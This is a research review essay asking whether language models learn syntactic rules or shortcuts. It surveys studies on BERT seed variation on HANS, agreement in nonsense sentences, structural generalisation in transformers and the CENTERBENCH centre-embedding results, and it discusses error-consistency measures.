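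These were small models trained for a single task, so their scores are weak evidence about current chat models. Repeating the training gave a more lasting result. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small added component that gives the answer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on the pairs that swapped subject and object.

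All 100 copies began as the same model, so any error profile measured before this training would have been identical for every copy and could not have predicted which ones would fail.

The choice of starting model adds further variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares models from repeated runs of BERT's original training. On the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, two models gave the same answer 88% of the time if they came from the same original run and 82% if they came from different ones.

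### Agreement in nonsense sentences

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, changed the words instead of the task. A model might choose the right verb in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To remove such clues, the researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words in real sentences with random ones of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where "finds" still has to match "stays" in number.

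Gulordava et al. (2018) trained LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the singular and plural forms of each target word. Italian speakers chose between the same forms.

| Tested on | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English LSTMs | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew LSTMs | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Russian LSTMs | 96.1% | 88.8% |
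| Italian LSTMs | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| Italian speakers | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| Italian model based on five-word sequences | 63.9% | 52.8% |

On nonsense sentences, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points for the Italian networks and 6.1 for people. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar sentences is not enough to show that a model lacks the grammar, since people who know the grammar show one too. The model based on word sequences, which depended on familiar combinations, fell almost to chance.

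The networks also tended to be more confident in the right form on sentences where more people chose it, both in ordinary sentences and in nonsense. These networks therefore made human-like errors and also generalised well. But the researchers did not test whether the networks that most resembled people also lost the least accuracy on the nonsense sentences, so the results do not show that human-like errors predict good generalisation.

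Later work gave a more mixed picture. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) notes that Lakretz and colleagues analyzed one of these networks, an LSTM. It combined subject tracking with a recency heuristic. GPT-Neo, a newer and much larger model, did little better than chance on Zacharopoulos and colleagues' odd sentences when the attractor was next to the verb.

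### The same training data, different rules

If the subject and the noun nearest the verb have the same number in every training sentence, a model can learn to match the verb to either one without making mistakes. There are then no errors to examine until the model is given sentences where the two nouns differ in number.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) concluded that transformers tend to learn the word-order rule in such cases. Researchers later found that some transformers switch to the structural rule if training continues long after accuracy on familiar sentences has levelled off. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that which rule a transformer learns depends on the training sentences and on chance.

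Small transformers were trained on two tasks, changing past-tense sentences into the present and turning statements into questions, with an artificial vocabulary of 72 words. The correct rule for questions moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training data for the question task contained only statements for which both rules gave the same result.

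The researchers trained 50 models on each set of sentences, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. Every model scored 100% on familiar kinds of sentence. Their results on the revealing sentences depended on a side task, in which the model simply repeated statements:

- When none of the repeated statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 models failed to learn the structural rule.
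- When all of them did, the models strongly favoured the structural rule.
- With some mixtures, the models that settled on a rule scored either 0% or 100%, depending on the seed. Others kept switching during training.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the repeated statements had fewer than five structures, models handled those structures but could not extend the rule to new ones. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on a rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) also found that removing the side task greatly reduced structural generalisation for questions but made little difference for changing tense.

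The models that ended at 0% and at 100% had both made no errors on familiar sentences, so their error patterns on those sentences could not have distinguished them. Ordinary English is less ambiguous because it contains many sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ.

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed such sentences and deeply nested ones from Wikipedia text. They trained models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture in two stages of 50 million tokens each. The first stage used English, German, Russian or Japanese text, with or without the revealing sentences. The second stage always used English text without them.

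The models chose the right verb in 56.0% of a large set of constructed pairs when both stages used English and neither contained the revealing sentences. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 61.5% when revealing sentences made up half of the first-stage text. Revealing sentences in German raised English accuracy by only 1.7 points, and Japanese ones raised it by 0.5 points. On a smaller set of natural sentences, the German sentences lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

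The benefit depended on shared vocabulary. The transfer failed when the researchers used English in both stages but gave its words different token numbers in each. So the models had not learned a rule abstract enough to apply when the tokens changed. Current models are trained on many thousands of times more text, but a rule that depends on particular tokens could still fail on rare words.

### Plausible and implausible nesting

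*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) presents CENTERBENCH, which combines unfamiliar structures with unfamiliar meanings. Its 360 centre-embedded sentences each have one to six clauses inside the main one. Half describe plausible events, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The other half give each noun another noun's actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

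The researchers argue that a model that worked out each sentence's structure should do equally well on both halves, while one that relied on typical events should do worse on the implausible half. They wrote 9,720 questions, six about every noun in every sentence. The easy questions ask what a noun did or who acted on it. The medium ones ask how many people or things the sentence mentions, or what "the entity that was chased" did. The hard ones ask about causes and consequences.

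The six models were the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the related R1 as DeepSeek-V3's reasoning version. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% at the first depth to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. Plausibility made little difference at the first two depths, but by the sixth the models scored over 9 points higher on plausible sentences. The table shows Claude's accuracy on the easy questions.

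| Clauses inside the main one | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 100% | 93% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 4 | 87% | 53% | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 84% | 51% | 100% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models rely more on meaning and less on structure as sentences become more complex. On these questions, reasoning reduced Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3 at the deepest level. The other two models gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

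The study's most prominent figures are larger, with median gaps of 14.6 points for DeepSeek, 22.6 for Gemini and 26.8 for Claude. The researchers took each model's median from 36 gaps, one for each combination of depth and kind of question. Claude's median is hard to reconcile with its scores. Its average gap across the easy, medium and hard questions at all six depths is about 8 points, with 22 on easy questions and less than 1 on the others. A median of 26.8 would require large gaps in opposite directions to cancel out within those groups, or a calculation that ignored the direction of the gaps.

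### What the plausibility gap means

A model can do better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones while still using sentence structure some of the time. Suppose a model uses structure to work out who did what in 40% of the deepest sentences. In the rest, it relies on what usually happens, which gives the right answer for 70% of plausible sentences and 5% of implausible ones. It would score 82% on the plausible sentences (40% + 0.6 × 70%) and 43% on the implausible ones (40% + 0.6 × 5%). The rates in this example are invented, but the resulting scores almost exactly match Claude's at the sixth depth.

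People also combine structure with plausibility. In Amouyal and colleagues' garden-path experiment, plausibility affected human answers more than sentence structure did. Under noisy-channel inference, using plausibility is good reasoning, because an implausible sentence is more likely to contain a mistake.

The results for different kinds of question do not fit the researchers' explanation very well. The gap was 27.6 points for questions about what a noun did and 15.1 for questions about who acted on it. But it was only 1.8 points for questions like "What did the entity that was chased do?", which require the model to connect two verbs through a noun that the question does not name. If models had stopped using sentence structure, the gap for these questions should have been at least as large.

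The hard questions are a poor test of whether a model understands sentence structure, at any depth. One question about "The dog that the mailman startled barked" is "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", and the expected answer is "none". Claude scored only 45% on hard plausible questions at the first depth but made almost no errors on the easy ones, so the wording probably caused many of the failures.

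The two halves also use different words. The implausible sentences contain strings such as "the elephant sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", whose rare verbs and stray prepositions could be confusing regardless of meaning. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, and they could not find enough verbs to keep the nouns constant. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the gap combines several effects.

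Scoring errors may have contributed a little. The researchers checked every automatic score for the plausible half by hand and corrected the 1.05% that were wrong, mostly for incomplete but acceptable answers about what a noun did. They don't report a full check of the implausible half. If that half had the same error rate, scoring errors could account for up to about 6 of the 27.6 points on questions about what a noun did.

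The comparison with people is the weakest. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence, with three people assigned to each of eight sentences, which were nested at most four levels deep. Every human score therefore comes from 18 answers about a single sentence. On plausible sentences, people scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% as depth increased. A fourth level of nesting is unlikely to make a sentence easier, so the final rise probably reflects the particular sentences or volunteers. The study cannot show that plausibility affects people less consistently than it affects models.

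Models have done better on simpler questions. Madhusudan and colleagues cite Hardt (2025), who asked only which noun performed which action and found that GPT-4 stayed accurate through three or four levels of nesting. Hardt did not vary plausibility, so the model could have used meaning to help it answer. Wang's *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* measured surprisal instead of asking questions. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 gave different surprisal to grammatical and ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences but did not reproduce people's all-or-nothing judgements. Surprisal is continuous, so it could hardly produce such judgements without a cut-off.

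### Invented languages and unfamiliar wording

Following instructions for an invented language is a harder test, because the usual patterns of English often lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of a Qwen model without examples of correct output. They collected 50 answers from each model for each rule.

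At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models can act on the meaning of an instruction, although familiar wording still strongly affects what they write. They aimed to show that this is possible, and a few clear successes are enough for that, but they don't establish how often the models would fall back on a shortcut.

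Liu and colleagues (2025) devised a new task in which people and models also behaved alike, as Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* describes. They showed 372 people and several models one example of a shortened sentence and asked them to shorten another. Both groups tended to delete whole phrases rather than arbitrary strings of words. Nothing in the task mentioned phrases, so this is some evidence that models use sentence structure in unfamiliar situations.

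Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, looked for failures that come only from unfamiliar wording. They tested five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of maths problems. A language model then rewrote each problem that a tested model had got wrong, copying the sentence structure of a problem the tested model had got right. The rewriting raised accuracy by 0.5 to 15.5 points.

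Those gains are hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote only the failed problems. They could not detect answers that changed from right to wrong, so the measured gain could never be negative. A fair test would also rewrite the correctly answered problems and repeat some of the failed ones unchanged. The rewriting may also have made the mathematics easier by removing parts of the story.

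They also found that failed problems had more complex sentences in most comparisons. But their complexity score includes the total number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, so a longer problem scores higher even if its sentences are simple. Longer problems may also need more steps.

### Whether shared errors predict shared failures

Image recognition is the closest comparison, because researchers there also want to know whether networks and people recognise things in the same way. Networks learn shortcuts from the background of a picture. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen mention a network that could identify monkeys but labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures usually appeared with people.

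Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on quite different pictures. Error consistency measures how much their errors overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person identifies 90% of the pictures and a network 80%, and they agree on 80%. By chance they would agree on 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74). So κ (kappa) is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A value of 0 means the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. The highest possible value for these two accuracies is about 0.62, because on at least 10% of all the pictures the person must be right and the network wrong.

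The 100 copies of BERT shared most of their errors on ordinary examples but differed widely in accuracy on unfamiliar sentences. On ordinary examples, two copies chose the same label 93.1% of the time on average, so they were both right or both wrong at least that often. With accuracies of about 84%, chance would produce 73% agreement, which puts κ at 0.74 or more. Yet their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. A moderate resemblance between a model's errors and people's is therefore a weak basis for predicting whether the model will fail on unfamiliar sentences.

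*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compares how the copies internally represented familiar sentences from MNLI. These representations were enough to distinguish the copies that used syntax on HANS from those that treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words, a difference that overall accuracy did not show.

Errors in one construction may not even predict errors in a closely related one. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tracked its performance on the 67 kinds of minimal pair in BLiMP. In 24 of them, the model on average assigned higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences both early in training and at the end. These included agreement across a relative clause, where the researchers suspect that the model favoured a verb that agreed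 with the noun beside it. But the model learned early to handle agreement when the distracting noun was in a phrase such as "of the cabinets".

None of the studies above tests directly whether models with more human-like error profiles lose less accuracy on unfamiliar sentences. Such a test would need models whose profiles vary. Wilson and colleagues' 32 models would not be suitable because, unlike people, they all made more errors when the wrong noun was next to the verb. Researchers would have to measure the profile on one set of sentences and the loss of accuracy on another. They would also have to compare models that do equally well on ordinary text, because otherwise a link could simply mean that better models do better on both measures.
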